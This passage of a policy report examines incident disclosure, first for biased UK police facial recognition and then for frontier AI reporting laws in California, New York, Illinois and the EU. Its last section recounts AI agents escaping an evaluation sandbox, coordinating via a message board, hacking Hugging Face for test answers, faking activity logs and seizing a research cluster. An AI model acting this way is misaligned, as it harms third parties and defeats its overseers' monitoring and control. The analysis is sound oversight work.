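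The council received complaints only from the police side. An officer who gets an empty result notices immediately and can tell a superior, but someone whom police question because of a wrong suggestion may never find out that software was involved. The people who controlled the setting therefore heard about the problems caused by the stricter option within a month, but never heard about most of those caused by the looser one.

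Outside overseers could not correct this imbalance, because they did not know about the test:

| Date | Who learned of the bias, or what happened |
| --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers |
| April 2025 | The laboratory delivers its final report |
| Late November 2025 | The data protection regulator |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the findings |
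| About a week later | Journalists reveal the raised threshold and its reversal |

A written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page gives the date for ministers. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said it was "disappointing" not to have known sooner, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. It had found out roughly 14 months later than the police chiefs. The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, who hold forces to account locally, said police had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

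The Home Office's published summary described a new algorithm, reissued training, and an upcoming inspection. It did not mention that police had already tried a stricter threshold and abandoned it.

### After the reversal became public

Publicity led to a lot of official activity. Liberty (2025), the civil liberties group whose journalists had worked on the story, called the revelation "deeply troubling". In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the home secretary to ask whether police were still using the old algorithm and how many people they had arrested because of a wrong match. The letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), cites a press report that police arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away after the laboratory's findings came out. Liberty reports that Alvi Choudhury was arrested over a burglary in a town he had never visited.

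The committee also asked how the Home Office was tracking such arrests. Six days later a minister told Parliament that the police inspectorate would look at whether any had occurred, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Ministers had known about the bias for 17 months by then.

The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that some investigators had not known that a search result was intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Others had acted on a match without enough corroboration, which in a small number of cases led to "inappropriate investigative action". Users had also uploaded blurred images and images with several faces. These findings weaken the main defence of the lower threshold, which depended on officers checking the software's results.

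Police in the UK ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's summary of the inspection. The Home Office and the police chiefs had refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use, but 74% is so far above 14% that the stricter setting was almost certainly never restored. It is unclear why the share is also above the original 56%. Forces may be submitting better images, or the two figures may cover different systems.

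The Home Office's chosen fix, a new algorithm, has been slow to arrive. In December 2025 the department expected to have it in operation during 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) said it would be available for forces to roll out "from next year". By then police will have spent more than two years using a system they know to be biased, although they could have raised the threshold at any time.

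The same announcement promised a law requiring independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using the technology. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked what "meaningful oversight" will look like in practice and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. The ICO has reviewed how forces use facial recognition and found compliance "inconsistent overall", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

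In Britain, Essex Police quickly paused its live facial recognition cameras after a University of Cambridge study found racial bias in the system, Liberty notes. It could do so without asking 40 other forces to accept fewer leads.

### The companies that *Gender Shades* named

Developers have sometimes responded much faster to embarrassment. In the best-known example, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs did worst on women with darker skin, and the study named the companies that sold the programs. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies.

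| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for this group fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had error rates about as high as those the named companies started with.

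The audit measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so it can't quite prove that the named companies improved more than the others, although people often cite it as proof. Those two might also have improved, from an even worse start. The named companies also knew which kind of photographs the researchers would use, so some of their gain may be specific to that test. Even so, changes this large within months of publication are hard to attribute to general progress in the technology, since two competitors had plainly not kept up.

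The companies had good reasons to act. Their customers could switch to a rival, and better accuracy for darker-skinned women improved the product for every buyer. A police force that uses biased software has no customers to lose, and in Britain the quickest remedy would have made the tool less useful to the officers using it.

### Causal studies from other industries

Economists have measured the effects of disclosure more rigorously in industries with long records and a natural comparison group, such as American mining. Since 2010 a federal law has required companies listed with the securities regulator to include their mine safety records in their financial reports. The government already published the same records online, so the law only made them more visible to investors. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu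 and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by these companies with mines that the law did not affect. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the comparison mines, while productivity fell by just under 1%.

Mine operators report their own injuries, so the 13% drop in injuries could partly reflect underreporting. But government inspectors write the citations, which fell by a similar amount. The drop in productivity also suggests that the companies did put more effort into safety.

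Press releases can have a larger effect. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began issuing one whenever the fines from an inspection exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000 or $45,000. Workplaces fined just below the cutoff had probably committed violations about as serious as those fined just above it, but they avoided the publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened at other workplaces near the two groups. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

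When the agency named a workplace, the effect was on neighbouring employers, who had seen what could happen to them. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers mainly feared the reaction of their workers, who might organise or leave. If police forces behaved the same way, a well-publicised finding against Detroit should have made other American departments more careful. But police wrongfully arrested Lipps, Dillon and Richardson years after Williams's case was national news.

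Laws that make companies tell people when their personal data has leaked have had a smaller effect. American states passed these laws in different years, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) could compare states before and after adoption. Their paper, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Some of that may have come from companies protecting data better, and some from customers freezing their credit after receiving a letter. The study could not fully separate the two. If customers' actions did contribute, then notifying people whom software has wrongly identified could also reduce harm, even if the deployer changes nothing.

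Hospital report cards are the main warning that disclosure can change behavior for the worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the statistics miss, and a surgeon worried about a bad score can decline a patient who looks likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these two states with those elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, the patients who received bypass surgery were healthier than before, with roughly 4–5% lower hospital spending in the previous year. Among the sickest heart attack patients, treatment cost more and outcomes got worse.

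In a Pennsylvania survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients. Published death rates could therefore improve while the patients who most needed surgery did worse.

### When disclosure worked

In the studies where disclosure reduced harm, the information reached people who could penalize a company and who might not otherwise have looked for it. The mine records had been public for years before they appeared in documents that investors read. People outside the company also usually produced the figures or could check them, as inspectors did in mines and workplaces and researchers did in *Gender Shades*. Doing less harm was also the easiest way to improve the figures, which was not true for the surgeons.

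The police cases meet these conditions unevenly:

| | Detroit's weekly reports | The Williams settlement | The British bias test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did it measure the harm? | No, only searches and leads | Partly, through the audit of past arrests | Yes, false matches by group |
| Did anyone outside produce or check the figures? | No | No, police audited themselves | Yes, the National Physical Laboratory |
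| Did it reach someone who could impose a cost? | Yes, the civilian board | Yes, a federal court | Ministers knew early; regulators and the public did not |
| Was reducing harm the easiest response? | The reports set no target | Largely, since fewer searches mean fewer errors | No, the remedy cost forces most of their leads |

Detroit's board had authority over policy but received no reports of errors to act on. Britain had an excellent measurement, but only the people the remedy would burden had seen it. If the ICO had known about it in September 2024, it could have asked the chiefs to justify the reversal when they made it, with evidence about how many of the lost leads were correct. None of the four routes could start where no report arrived, as in Virginia, or where deployers decided what to leave out, as in New Orleans and under New York's Local Law 144.

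The settlement worked despite scoring poorly on outside checking, probably because it did not depend on a published figure. It told detectives what to do before an arrest, and the prosecutor and the defence could see any breach in the case file. But the decline in searches could have the same flaw as the hospital report cards. A detective who faces two levels of approval and a possible lawsuit may stop using the software even for a murder in which it would have found the right man. The nine searches in 2025 could reflect officers avoiding bad leads or avoiding trouble, and only a record of which leads were right would show which.

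The same missing record would limit a stronger regulator in Britain. The planned watchdog would have the power to go to court, a condition the bias test did not meet. But the government's announcement describes only tests before use and does not mention a duty to record false matches afterwards. Without those records, the watchdog would know how an algorithm performed in a laboratory, but to learn about false matches in use it would still have to wait for someone like Choudhury to find a journalist.

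## What frontier AI laws count as a reportable incident

Unlike the police laws in Maryland and Massachusetts, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires reports of failures, not only of use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*), and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of it. But all three laws define a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that a developer might not have to report the theft of a frontier model.

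### Who has to report in California

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

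*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that outside analysts believed only a few models had crossed the threshold. It pointed out that models below the threshold can be risky too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models a US government centre had found far easier to hijack than similar American ones. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

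Deployers have no duty to report. Suppose a hospital builds a prescribing assistant on a frontier model, and the assistant harms a patient. SB 53 does not require the hospital to tell the state or the developer, and the developer's reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A failure can therefore be lost at the second stage of the feedback channel, because the people who noticed it don't have to report it.

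Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the state can fine only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The law lists four kinds of incident:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has copied the model.
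2. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", a term the law defines separately.
3. An incident in which there is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
4. Deception by the model itself, when it "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer relies on. The deception must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

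A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

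Three of the four categories require harm that has already happened, and the second seems to require a great deal of it. On the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens. If a frontier model acting alone shut down a hospital chain's billing system and cost the chain $900 million, the developer would then not have to report it under that category. A broader reading would include smaller harms from the same kind of risk, but developers have little reason to adopt it.

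The third category has no minimum level of injury. If a developer lost control of a model and someone broke a finger as a result, the developer would have to report it. The law does not define "loss of control", so it is difficult to decide what qualifies.

Only the fourth category can include a near miss. Its exception for evaluations is sensible because developers deliberately provoke deception in tests, and requiring them to report every instance would overwhelm the state with reports from good safety work. But the category leaves out models that deceive their users or other companies. It also lets the developer judge whether the risk of a catastrophe rose "materially", a judgment few outsiders could check. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said that even the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face,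 a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet the reporting threshold.

An earlier version of the bill was broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm", cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

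In the law's whistleblower chapter, which may preserve part of the older definition, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects but does not affect what the company must report.

A high threshold for reporting keeps costs down for developers and lets a small office concentrate on the gravest cases. But as Singer and Phillips-Robins noted, governments may then learn too little to deal with future harms. This is a serious drawback in a law meant to give early warning of catastrophes, because the most useful reports would be about incidents that happened before anyone was hurt.

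### What California receives and publishes

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report has to contain only four facts:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
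- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the internal use of a model

SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to name the model version, explain the cause or describe a fix. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. NHTSA's crash form covers far more than SB 53 requires, including the software version.

The second item on the list also means that a developer must decide that an incident qualifies before reporting it. NHTSA's order gives carmakers much less discretion.

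Cal OES might be able to ask for more information on its own form, since the law sets a minimum. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, says California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. This is useful, particularly for deployers, who may see harm that the developer does not. But few outsiders could establish that a model had deceived its developer, and Cal OES does not have to review the public's reports, as it does developers'.

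Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries could reveal a near miss that fell outside the four categories, but a developer could describe a weakness in its controls without listing the times a model had exploited it.

The public cannot obtain any of these documents through a records request. Cal OES and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined.

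There are so few frontier developers that a detailed account of one incident in that summary could easily identify the company. Cal OES may therefore have to leave out the facts that other developers could learn from. A summary that reports no incidents will be as ambiguous as Virginia's missing reports, partly because SB 53 does not require developers to confirm that they had none.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The law does not expressly give Cal OES the power to investigate an incident or order a developer to change a model.

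### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act. Under that version, reportable incidents could include breaches by outsiders and alarming behaviour by the models, and fines could reach $30 million, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as closer to California's SB 53. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats SB 53's four categories of reportable incident word for word. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

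The final New York law is still stricter than California's about timing. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. In California, a company could argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. New York's wording makes that delay harder to defend, and NHTSA's order does the same for carmakers.

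Incident reports in New York go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules and might use that power to clarify terms such as "loss of control", but it could not remove the injury requirement from the statute. Its annual report, due from January 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the law. California also requires a yearly review, but only of which models and developers the law should cover, not of what counts as an incident.

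Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions as nearly identical, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same four facts for a report to include. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

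New York and Illinois can each fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company failed to report an incident covered by all three states' laws, its fines for a first violation in each state could total $3 million.

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers compliance with the developer's published safety framework, according to Carahsoft, a government technology supplier. In California and New York, that framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If Illinois has the same requirement, an auditor could check whether the company is looking for incidents at all. California and New York don't require anyone to check this.

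From January 2027, California's longer deadline will probably matter little, because a developer whose model operates in all three states will have to report the same incident to New York and Illinois within three days. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard, which could make the three state laws a national standard in practice.

### Attempts to change or displace the state laws

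OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). His order cannot change a definition in a statute, so the law's four categories of reportable incident stay the same until the legislature amends them.

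Congress could override all three laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States might argue that incident reporting concerns how models behave after development, but SB 53 also covers incidents inside the company, so this argument would not protect all of its reporting requirements.

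A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft is known to have become law. The administration could also challenge state laws in court under Executive Order 14365 (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

California and New York can each accept reports made under an equivalent federal scheme instead of reports under their own. New York would still require developers to send it a copy at the same time, but California would not. If California approved a federal scheme, it could therefore depend on federal officials to tell it about incidents.

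### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software for hiring, policing and other sensitive uses that the Act lists, as well as AI in some regulated products. Under Article 73, the provider, usually the developer, must report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

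- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU definition is much broader than the American one. A single death qualifies, even without any loss of control, and because the definition includes harm caused "indirectly", it can cover cases where a doctor relied on a wrong result. The fundamental rights category could include a wrongful arrest after a false match. Deployers that identify a serious incident must tell the provider, although police can leave out sensitive operational data.

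Article 73 requires the provider to report once it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike SB 53, Article 73 also links reporting to correction. After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

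In practice, though, Article 73 does not yet apply, because it depends on the EU's high-risk rules to determine which systems are high-risk. The EU has postponed those rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", has applied to new models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

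The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign voluntarily, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
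| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a fundamental rights breach | 15 days |

Developers that sign the Code agree to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports should cover the chain of events, the root cause, their response and any related pattern of near misses they have detected. An engineer could learn far more from such a report than from the four facts California requires. A developer that has not signed the Code must still obey Article 55, but it can argue about what counts as undue delay.

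Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

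### The five duties compared

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, in force | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Cal OES; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
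| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours in urgent cases | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Nearly identical | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours in urgent cases | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
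| EU Article 73, mostly from December 2027 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | No duty to publish reports | Set by each member state |
| EU Article 55, in force | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish reports | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

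The Illinois publication date comes from Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a local news report written before the governor signed the bill.

### Two invented incidents

Suppose a man in Lyon with depression talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night for a month. It runs on a frontier model whose developer has signed the EU's Code. The chatbot encourages him to kill himself, and he does. On 1 March 2027, his sister sends the developer the transcripts.

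The three American laws would probably not require a report. One death falls far short of their definition of a catastrophe, and the chatbot did not deceive its developer. The only category that might apply is loss of control causing death. The developer could argue that it never lost control, because it ran the chatbot on its own servers and could have switched it off at any time. A regulator might reply that a chatbot that ignores its safety training is out of control in the relevant sense. If the developer accepted this, it would have to report to New York and Illinois by 4 March and to California by 16 March.

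In Europe, Article 73 would probably not apply even after 2027, since an ordinary chatbot is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the model was reasonably likely to have contributed to the death, the developer would have until 11 March to report it to the AI Office under the Code. The definition includes indirect causes, and the transcripts would make the chatbot's involvement hard to dismiss, even if the developer blamed the man's depression.

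Now suppose the developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that criminals have copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt, but the thieves could remove the model's safeguards and use it to plan attacks, and the developer could not correct or switch off their copy.

None of the three states would require a report of the theft alone. The first category covers stolen weights but requires a death or bodily injury. The second and third also require harm, and the fourth requires deception by the model. If someone used the stolen copy to injure people in June, the developer might have to report a theft it had known about since March. The Code would require a report to the AI Office by 6 March, and New York's original bill might have required one too.

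The fourth category could apply, even though nobody was hurt, if the model had deceived the developer's monitoring during ordinary work and copied its own weights to an outside server. The developer would then have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours if it accepted that the escape had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

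## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face as a test of the reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, and state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition of a reportable incident, so the case tests all three laws.

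OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and had confined the agents to an isolated environment. The agents escaped, reached the internet and looked for the answers to the test, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an experimental model that the company never meant to release.

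The difficulty of the test seems to have contributed to the intrusion. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but many kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it.

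### Eight weeks from warning to disclosure

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices the messages and the internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity crashes an internal service |
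| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents get back onto the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
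| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their findings |

The warning in late May did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. According to OpenAI, they did not know that the agents had built a message board, or realise why the agents' communication mattered. They treated the outage as a security fault, closed the gaps they knew about and let the tests resume, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face.

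Hugging Face noticed the attack first and stopped it on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described more than 17,000 recorded events and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. A victim can usually describe such an attack, but the developer is much better placed to link it to a particular test. For five days, the public knew about the break-in but not whose agents had carried it out.

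It is unclear how OpenAI found out. In its July announcement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The California Attorney General's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Both accounts could be partly true if the 19 July alert concerned only OpenAI's network and OpenAI learned the rest from Hugging Face.

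### What OpenAI disclosed and what it kept back

OpenAI published far more than the four facts that SB 53 would have required. Its August account included the embarrassing detail that a team had seen warning signs in May. It also described the unsolvable tasks and the agents' tendency to adopt one another's goals, which other developers can look for in their own tests. A report to California would have been confidential, so the public and most other developers learned more from the voluntary disclosure than they would have from a mandatory one.

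The company also let two outside groups investigate how the agents had behaved: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that around 1,200 agents had discovered the message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

But OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They received material from only 18 days, 26 June to 13 July. This period began about a month after the OpenAI team noticed the first signs and ended on the day the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. Over the next six days, the agents gained full control of a research cluster there.

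METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Independent researchers therefore studied what the models did, but the public had to rely on OpenAI to learn what its staff did. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, thought the researchers had done a good job but told Mission Local that they had barely addressed the company's organisational failures. He added that it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when.

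Some limits on the researchers may have been reasonable, because they specialise in how models behave and a company under investigation has legal reasons not to let outsiders judge its staff in public. But the researchers could not pursue why nobody acted on the warning in May, which is probably the most useful question for preventing another incident.

OpenAI's early disclosures were also incomplete. A week after the announcement, the company added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. At that point it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Early reports of a complicated attack are often incomplete, and OpenAI did label its findings preliminary. Still, no regulator had given it a deadline for a full report or a list of questions to answer.

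### Was it a critical safety incident?

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the three states' shared definition of a reportable incident to the attack. They ruled out the three categories that require harm because the attack had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. The fourth category, deception by the model, requires a developer to report an incident only if it meets all three of the category's elements.

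**Deception of the developer.** The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which might qualify. But Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the agents might just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July there was no public evidence about whether they had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs that METR and Redwood described a month later make this element much easier to satisfy, because an agent that falsifies a record of its own activity is interfering with monitoring, whether or not software can have intentions.

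The law covers deception only if it occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this condition as decisive, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment. As far as they knew, OpenAI had not designed it to make models deceive the company or attack a real business.

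Their reading fits the text better. "This behavior" most naturally refers to the deception described earlier in the same sentence, so the exclusion should cover tests of whether a model will deceive its developer, but not every test during which a model does so. KQED's reading would let a developer avoid reporting almost any deception by a model it was evaluating. The exclusion also can't cover everything the agents did, because the first messages and the first unauthorised internet access occurred during training runs in May, before the evaluation that led to the attack.

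Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to meet. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the ways a catastrophic risk can arise under the law, but the damage was far below the law's threshold. They argue that greater hacking skill alone can't be enough, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes it somewhat more dangerous.

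There is also a reasonable argument that the incident did increase the risk. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and evidence that agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. A model that can break into a technology company unprompted might also break into a hospital. The answer depends partly on the baseline for measuring the increase, which the statute does not specify. The incident greatly raised a well-informed observer's estimate of the risk, but it may only have revealed a danger that the model already posed.

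Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether the law covered the attack. They also object to making the requirement to file a short report depend on so many contested facts. Working out whether a model deceived anyone, or how dangerous it has become, often takes the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to prompt. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August. METR and Redwood published their findings three weeks after that deadline.

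The requirement for injury may have mattered more in May than in July. If SB 53 had required developers to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the unauthorised internet access had counted, the 15-day deadline would have expired by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Someone at OpenAI would have had to decide whether the episode was reportable, which might have brought it to the attention of the leaders who later missed it. The report itself might not have prevented the attack, because SB 53 does not expressly let the state order changes to a model.

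### California's explanation

The state took a firmer view than Arnold and Llerena. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. OpenAI and the outside researchers published their findings 16 days later, so he may not have known about the faked logs.

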